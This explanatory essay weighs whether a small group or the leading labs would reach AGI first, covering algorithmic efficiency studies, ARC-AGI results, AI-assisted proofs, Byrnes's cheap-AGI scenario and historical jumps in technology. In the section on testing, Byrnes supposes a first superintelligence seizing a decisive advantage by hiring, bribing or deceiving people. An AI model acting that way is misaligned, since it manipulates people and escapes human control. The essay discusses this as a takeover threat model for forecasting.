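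Much of the missing progress seems to appear only in larger training runs. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and compared how fast they improved. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, but to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. If each design's error falls as a power of the computing *C*, the transformer's advantage also follows a power law:

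gain = *k* × *C*^*p*

With *p* = 0.3, for instance, a tenfold gain at 10¹⁷ operations becomes a 316-fold gain at 10²². Gundlach and colleagues extended their own curves to typical budgets of 2023. They put the gain from the transformer at 352, the gain from DeepMind's 2022 formula for balancing model size against training text at 3.7, and the gain from everything else at 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

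Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer and DeepMind's formula account for 88 percent of the total.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a curve across several orders of magnitude, and a better-tuned LSTM could reduce it. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better training data might explain some of the difference, but the researchers did not test this. Their analysis also stopped at 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released a year later, at least offers some support for the same conclusion. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that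 helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek was behind the leading labs, so useful ideas of this kind don't come only from them.

The two ideas that account for most of the gain required very different amounts of computing. The transformer needed only eight chips, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to arrive at its formula, so a university group could hardly have found it. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the formula came late partly because the experiments were so expensive, and partly because the mistake it corrected made little difference until models became very large.

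A small group may also fail to recognize a good idea if the idea's value grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large models better. A small group that invented such an algorithm would probably abandon it, while a leading lab could try it at several sizes and see the trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough computing power to use them, so a small project that found a brilliant method would gain nothing from it without more chips. That conclusion applies to methods that resemble those of the past decade. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that AGI will come from a different kind of method, which needs very little computing power and which researchers will find by experimenting with toy models.

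### What the efficiency studies leave out

Byrnes guesses that since 2018, improvements to the core learning algorithm beyond the transformer have made training less than ten times more efficient, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. That is a 600-fold saving, which Byrnes divides roughly as follows:

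| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The division is a guess by Byrnes, who admits he has never trained a language model. If it is about right, the largest saving came from data. Better data can favor either leading labs or small groups. Nanochat uses a public collection of educational web pages, so anyone can benefit, but leading labs also spend billions of dollars a year on expert-written material that they don't share.

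Byrnes doesn't count preference training or reasoning as efficiency gains. A reader of an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that he should, since a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred such a model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and this supports the objection. Gundlach and colleagues also leave reasoning out of their total, but they cite an estimate that reasoning is worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing for the first stage of training. OpenAI was the first to use both methods at scale, so studies that omit them understate what leading labs have contributed.

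### Small teams on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good place to look for ideas from small teams, because solving them doesn't require a store of knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is how he defines AGI.

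*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore company Sapient, described a network with 27 million parameters that solved 41 percent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set. The network has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design based on the brain. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI contest, tested the model on hidden puzzles and reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that it solved 32 percent of them, and 2 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 set.

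The brain-like design mattered little. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original. The outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in so that the model can improve it, mattered more. Allowing up to eight passes instead of one doubled the score.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, kept the loop and removed most of the rest. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the resulting Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters. The model holds the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it revises the notes several times and then the answer. It solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37 and 5 percent, but well behind xAI's Grok 4 at 67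 and 16 percent. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

So far this method hasn't carried over to general tasks. Both models learn a separate label for each puzzle, and ARC Prize found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can't attempt a puzzle whose label it didn't see in training. It has to be trained on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve that puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can't write text. It also needs different versions for different puzzles, and the version that solved 87 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes.

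AlexNet was narrow too, since it could only classify images, but networks of its kind kept improving as researchers made them larger. The Tiny Recursive Model got worse when Jolicoeur-Martineau added layers, probably because it had so little training data. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) later reported a score of 59.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with 13.6 million parameters, but found that extra capacity helped only on some kinds of problem.

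The results of the wider contest were similar. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams took part and the best solved 24 percent of ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro, released around the end of the contest, solved 31 percent of a different set of hidden puzzles, at 81 cents each. The start-up Poetiq then wrote software that has Gemini propose solutions, check them and try again, which raised the score to 54 percent and the cost to $31 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues expect the labs to build general improvements of this kind into their own products, which would leave companies like Poetiq only the specialized ones.

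### Ideas from a rented model

Poetiq added its own idea to a rented model, but a rented model can also supply the idea. On 23 November 2026, three academics published a new method for finding minimum spanning trees (Khanna, Putterman and Song, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*). A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. For decades, theorists had wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The best earlier one was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network a computer could store, so the practical gain is small. But the problem was hard enough that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked on it for about two years, according to her husband, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been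 drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas in the proof were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. A leading lab had built the model, but outsiders chose the problem and published the answer.

Other theorists used rented models in the same month, to varying degrees. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first algorithm in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on network congestion, and the researchers then simplified it. For *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026), the author already had an improved algorithm from a master's thesis, and an OpenAI model suggested a simpler formulation that led to a better result.

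Rented models help outsiders produce results, and nobody can take back a published algorithm. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) cited the spanning-tree paper before the month was over. But anyone can rent the same models, so renting doesn't give one outsider much advantage over another. The labs can also use their models before release and run them on a larger scale. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes how OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day in October. One proved a conjecture that Moshkovitz had worked on for years. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and asked Astra, the lab's own model, to piece together some of its claims.

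Small AI projects also have more trouble checking their ideas, because a new training method is harder to check than a proof. The three academics could verify their algorithm by careful reading, but an AI developer has to run experiments, which must be large when an idea's benefits appear at scale. A small project can use a rented model to generate such ideas, but renting the model doesn't provide the chips to test them.

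Outsiders have some protection against losing access to the leading labs' models. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI through paid plans, so neither company alone could have cut off all access. If both had, open-weight models would still have been available, though these are less capable.

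## Could a small group reach AGI first by a different method?

A small group could reach AGI first if the right method needs very little computing power and no better-equipped group adopts it in time. Steven Byrnes expects both. He has a good argument that a better method exists, but his estimates of its computing needs and speed are guesses. His critics expect early versions to be weak, expensive and easy to notice. The leading labs' models can now make discoveries that people had failed to make for generations, so one of those models might find the method first.

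### From the cortex to the basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit into the small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to this design. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and simulations based on those theories are still rudimentary.

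He thinks language models lack this core. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. A group of children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he says a model trained on text without grammar would never produce any.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. He also thinks the new method will look unimpressive until it is almost finished, because whatever stops it from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from doing anything that language models can't. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It took a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond. He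 estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which language models need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

| Step | Support that Byrnes gives |
|---|---|
| A simpler and more efficient learning algorithm exists | Argued from the cortex |
| Language models will never become superintelligent | Stated as a belief, "which I won't argue for here" |
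| One gaming card could train the new kind of AI | A guess, based on opinions about what the brain computes |
| Little research separates "seemingly irrelevant" from superintelligence | Argued, but the figure of 0–30 person-years is a guess |
| This takes two years at most, and possibly no time at all | A guess that depends on the previous two steps |
| Tens of thousands of actors could then build one | Follows if training is that cheap |

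Byrnes argues that once a program learns as well as a person, its developers can give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. He expects all this to happen before anyone puts the new AI to work, in a world much like today's. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't require the AI to improve itself.

The first step is the best supported, though critics dispute it too. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that all these designs might share the same limitation. A third found it odd to infer a simple algorithm from an organ as messy as the brain. Byrnes replied that much of the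 mess is irrelevant to building an AGI, such as the part of the brain that specifies which muscles to contract when vomiting.

### One graphics card, or a thousand?

Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in 58 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $28,000.

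Enough processing speed is easier to get than enough memory. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its neurons. A commenter calculated that storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while the best gaming graphics card of 2025 held 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. Even on the most generous assumptions the commenter could justify, the AI would need 250 gigabytes.

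This is a serious objection to the idea that a single gaming card would be enough, but a much weaker one to the idea that a small group could succeed. Eight gaming cards hold 250 gigabytes. The full 100 terabytes would fill about 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, which cost $22 million a year to rent. That would rule out hobbyists and most universities, leaving far fewer than tens of thousands of possible builders, but a well-funded neolab could easily afford it.

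### Would early versions give it away?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to build a weak, inefficient version of any new method before they build a good one. They could combine this early version with language models, so progress would stay on the existing trend. The method would probably also work first on an enormous cluster of chips. Greenblatt thinks somebody with far more hardware would use the same method to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

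He also denied that a simple idea must be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get there. AlphaZero itself, by his estimate, would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best. For general AI he expects slower returns near the top of the human range, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing. The same climb is about 5.5 standard deviations, so at that rate it would take

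10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computing.

If reaching a skilled human's level costs $28,000, as Byrnes's figures imply, reaching strongly superhuman ability would cost $0.8 million to $8 million at AlphaZero's rate and about $1 billion at the slower rate. A small group could afford this only at AlphaZero's rate. Better algorithms would reduce both costs, but finding them would take time, during which others could catch up.

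Byrnes agreed that the method will work badly before it works well. He expects the early versions to attract no attention, because they won't do anything that language models don't already do better and more cheaply. Researchers would also make the algorithm efficient during this phase, as some are already trying to do. He couldn't think of an obstacle that would keep the new AI from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments once it could do impressive work.

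Another commenter suggested a candidate. Evolution improves a brain in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. If the human brain depends on twenty separate innovations, a developer who has found a few of them might have an AGI that is very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and might still need years to find the rest. Someone else objected that copying a finished machine is different from evolving one. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a brain-like AI with important parts missing would not impress anyone.

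Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt saw no reason why developers couldn't also train a brain-like system on human text to get useful results sooner. Byrnes thought this would hold the system back. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, and a reflex to repeat his words would get in the way of her learning. Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before DeepMind's, which played fairly well until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison doesn't fit the basement scenario, because it suggests that language models will first automate a large share of human work, and that the new method will then overtake them over a year or two with vast computing resources.

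This dispute is partly about what counts as noticing a new method. For Byrnes, a method becomes relevant when it does something language models can't, so every improvement in language models makes a rival method harder to spot. But investors no longer wait for results. They have given billions of dollars to neolabs with unusual methods and no product. They could still overlook a few academics with a toy model, though the academics would probably have published it.

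### Can a small group test what it has built?

An AI that learns by trial and error has to see the results of its attempts. One commenter thought this could take a lot of resources from the start, and that a group might not be able to hide it. Byrnes had earlier imagined an AI that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading about it and playing with the code, and ends up understanding it better than any expert. That example suits his case unusually well because an AI can run code and see the result at once. His other example was an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at the same time, and the commenter replied that people would notice it hiring the resources.

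A second critic observed that even a human brain achieves little without years of upbringing, so the right algorithm might look useless until it got the right education. Byrnes thought that a simulation where the AI could move around and stack blocks, plus access to the internet and especially YouTube, would probably be enough. He expected training to take a couple of weeks. Human childhood is much longer, but a program can run faster than a brain and learn from many experiences in parallel.

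These answers make it plausible that a small group could train and test an AI that is good at reading, programming and mathematics. They are less convincing for skills that depend on slow feedback. For example, Byrnes says AGI should be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in revenue, but that takes years however fast the founder thinks.

Byrnes also expects the first superintelligence to have a decisive strategic advantage, because so many opportunities to gain money and power would open up within months. A commenter argued that the AI would still depend on human industry for electricity, chips and repairs, perhaps for years, so it would have to keep people's cooperation during that time. Byrnes replied that it could get people to work for it by hiring, bribing or deceiving them. The commenter later accepted that an AI with its own solar panels and robots could eventually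 rebuild what it needed, though slowly and with difficulty.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that the breakthroughs behind very profitable technologies seldom come many years later than they could have, but he offers some exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcases are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars trying to invent them.

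The Riemann hypothesis was a better example, because many brilliant people had looked for a proof and there was a million-dollar prize. Byrnes supposed that nobody had found one because it was hard. He said companies might have solved it, "but not necessarily", if they had spent billions on it for a decade, as they had on AI. He added that the proof need not be complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

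Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some trivial cases, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians know as precisely as possible how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

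On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked the code and confirmed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which expressed "full confidence" in the result.

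Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because generations of talented people had failed to find a proof despite a large reward. His doubt about investment looks weaker. Companies spent billions on general-purpose models, not on this problem, and one of those models then helped to solve it. The proof isn't elegant so far, though somebody may still find a short one. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages.

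The proof is stronger evidence against a different part of the argument. Byrnes rejected the possibility that language models would discover the new method themselves. He expected them to remain helpful tools, like Google or the free software that researchers use to build neural networks. In Alpöge's account, Claude did more than a search engine could. Borretti (2026), in *Re: Riemann*, quotes him as saying that he had prepared for the problem since his student days, and that he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that he had seen together in a simpler setting. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If such a model can also help find a learning algorithm, early access to their own models gives the leading labs an advantage in the search.

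This still doesn't show that language models will reach AGI, or that they can find what Byrnes is looking for. A theory of the cortex, like a new training method, is harder to check than a proof. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026), by the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic, similarly distinguishes mathematical proof from a science that relies on evidence, experiments and data. An expert also guided Claude for months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

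One mathematician worked with one model, which is a small team, but the model came from a leading lab and he was on its staff, so the case doesn't fit the picture of either a big lab effort or a small independent project. Outsiders can do some of this work too. VentureBeat also reports that a 16-year-old student solved several combinatorial conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

The months before the proof partly support Byrnes on the question of warning. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came about three months later. People had seen the early version and knew who had made it, but they misjudged how much work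 remained. AI's involvement did not surprise Häggström (2026), who recalls in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* predicting in September 2025 that AI would be involved if anyone solved the problem soon.

### How long until the next paradigm?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI need not be far away even if language models cannot become AGI, though many people who doubt language models conclude that it must be. He thinks a new paradigm would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. If so, the field may need one more advance as large as the transformer of 2017 or, at most, as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

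To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years can expect to last about *t* more. The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between one big advance and the next. There is then a 25 percent chance that today falls in the last quarter of the interval. In that case, the time still to come is at most a third of the time that has already passed. More generally, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years is

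*P*(wait > *x*) = *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

Setting this to 0.75 gives *x* = *t*/3, and setting it to 0.5 gives *x* = *t*.

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% | 26% |
| Like deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% | 39% |

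Alexander therefore thinks that even people who consider language models a dead end should put the chance of the next paradigm arriving within three to five years at one in four. He treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI has begun to help them. Byrnes said in 2025 that the next paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years, but the formula gives that range a probability of only about 37 percent, with a substantial chance of both an earlier and a later arrival.

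The calculation is a good answer to anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away, but a poor forecast. Its result depends on which past advance it counts from. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024, and anyone who counts those as a paradigm would get a 25 percent chance of another within eight months. The formula also estimates when the next advance of a certain size will arrive, whether or not it leads to AGI. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and leads to AGI falls from 25 percent to about 12 percent.

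### Would the leading labs take over the new method?

Alexander also argues that a leading lab willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the chips. If language models stop improving, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try existing proposals, and then progress to continue from where it stopped.

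The labs could afford this. Testing one proposal on 10,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Fifty such tests would cost $720 million, less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2025. The hardware would probably suit the new method too, since Byrnes himself expects existing graphics chips to work well enough once somebody has written the software.

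A lab can realistically catch up within a few months on a method that somebody has already shown to work. DeepSeek took four months to release a rival to OpenAI's o1. Recognizing a promising method takes longer when nobody has demonstrated it at scale. Google had the transformer and plenty of chips, but OpenAI built GPT-3 first. A lab can also reject a good idea after a brief test because nobody has learned to tune it yet, and it can only try proposals it knows about.

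Astral Codex Ten also assumes that the labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If that is right, small groups will be largely alone in pursuing unusual methods until language model progress slows, and one of these groups might reach AGI first. Alexander's reassurance about continuity applies only if language models stall before the new method works. The assumption may be too strong, though, because outsiders don't know how many unpublished methods the labs are exploring.

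A leading lab could catch up with a small group under some of Byrnes's own estimates. If 30 person-years of work remain when a method first looks promising, a team of 15 needs two years. A lab with 300 researchers on the same problem would need a little over five weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. They can't, but even at a fifth of that efficiency, the lab would finish in six months. A small group would therefore have to keep its method secret or complete most of the work before anyone took it seriously. If almost no work remains when the method first looks promising, as at the low end of Byrnes's range, the labs would have no time to react.

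### What other researchers expect

Opinions about whether AGI needs a new paradigm differ between fields. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as a continuous path to superintelligence. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

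The survey is from 2025, which is old for this field. Since then, the developers of language models have done far more than add data and chips. They have expanded the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and one of these models has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A respondent who said no could take this as evidence of having been wrong, or as evidence that scaling needed new ideas. The answer depends on what counts as a current approach, which the survey question didn't define.

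Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs works on world models, still rejects language models as the route to AGI. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may come from another form of deep learning, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. If LeCun is right, the leading labs could still use much of what they have, including their chips.

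Ilya Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to establish scaling, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He said that today's models generalize far worse than people do, and he estimated that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. He also argued that more computing helps to build the best system but that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest amount, a claim his own company depends on.

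Greenblatt gives a 3 percent chance that a basement team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He puts 65 percent on language models being the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035, which leaves 35 percent for everything else. Dividing 3 by 35 suggests that he would give the basement team only about one chance in twelve even if language models turn out to be the wrong route. This is rough, because the two estimates rest on different conditions. The 3 percent also excludes slower versions of the scenario. Byrnes allows up to two years, so a small group that took one year would confirm most of what he predicted but wouldn't count towards Greenblatt's estimate.

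## How often does a technology jump ahead of its trend?

Technologies rarely gain more than a century's progress at once, and when they do, it is usually in a feature such as size or range. No such jump has happened on a broad measure of AI. In 2026 the best models were about half a year ahead of their earlier trend, but on one narrow test the top score rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months.

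### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress, and it subtracts the time that passed since the last record:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later someone reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. By this measure, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its trend all at once has not jumped.

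Chess programs are a good real example because the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated them for decades by playing them against one another. The best program's rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. A year later it was 3,238. At the earlier rate, that 303-point gain would have taken a little over five years, so the jump put chess programs about four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and this is the only smaller jump it singles out.

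Even those four years overstate the improvement in software. The association moved to faster computers just as a new version of the leading program, Rybka, came out. The average program gained about 120 points at the time, probably because of the faster computers. Without those points, Rybka's jump was about two years. The top rating then barely moved, and at the end of 2012 it was 3,221, almost exactly on the trend from 1984 to 2007.

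### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a hundred. Many of these occurred in trends too noisy or sparse for anyone to say what to expect next. The investigation counts a jump as robust if it clearly departed from an established trend, and ten events produced robust jumps of more than a hundred years.

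| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The businessman Cyrus Field |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field again |
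| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | The German army |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 | Two airmen in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | A public port authority |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | The American government |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The Soviet Union |
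| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 | University researchers |

The researchers looked for jumps deliberately, so their sample contains more of them than a random sample would. They collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora and a cash bounty, among other places, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. About a third of the trends they examined contained a robust jump of more than a century of progress, and they treat that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

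On average, each trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year. At that rate, the chance over twenty years is about 2 percent. The choice of trends inflates the annual estimate, but long early periods with few jumps in some trends lower it. Most of the jumps came after 1800.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers fit to the earlier records. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing by the same amount or the same percentage each year. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

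Most jumps occurred in features that were desirable but not the main purpose of the technology. Sixteen trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had a total of 73 jumps of more than ten years. Six trends that more closely measured how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, had two such jumps, and neither exceeded a century. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were cheaper for the same explosive power.

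### How small steps can produce a jump

Some of the ten jumps needed no sudden advance in the technology itself. As Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history*, aircraft in 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but their range was too short to cross the Atlantic. Both range and speed improved over the next sixteen years. When an aircraft could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the best ship, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in one day even though aircraft had been improving for years.

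To work at all, intercontinental missiles had to beat the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the ocean it must start at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace thinks that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. *Description vs simulated prediction*, an essay about the same investigation, distinguishes how progress happened from how well people could have predicted it, which a study of jumps can confuse. A jump that is surprising given earlier Atlantic crossings could be an ordinary step in the progress of rockets.

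These cases and the totals support Robin Hanson's argument that innovation consists mostly of small improvements. In the average trend, 14 percent of all progress came from robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The other 86 percent includes some smaller or less certain jumps. But the researchers chose trends that were likely to jump, so jumps probably account for less of the progress in a typical trend.

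In a related argument, Paul Christiano says that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning to answer people who expect a jump because software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good. Copying an AGI would therefore cause a jump only if the AGI were already far better than the software it replaced. Christiano's argument is strongest where many developers are trying to do the same thing and a weak version is useful. It is weaker for the transatlantic flight, because flying halfway across the ocean does not set a record.

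### Would AGI be an exception?

First-of-a-kind inventions need separate treatment because AI Impacts can't measure a jump without at least two earlier records. The number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one when the first is built, which is technically infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. It argues that a new invention that matters will also move some broader measure that already has a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This seems right for the economic effects of AGI, but it is less reassuring about a danger that nobody has been measuring. AI Impacts also admits that its search may have missed jumps in very broad measures.

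AGI might be an exception if intelligence depends on a single simple algorithm. A simple technology takes few steps to discover, so if it is valuable, each step could be worth a great deal. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. Two of the ten large jumps followed surprises in basic science: nuclear fission and a new class of superconductors. But Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of similar importance, and few led directly to a new capability.

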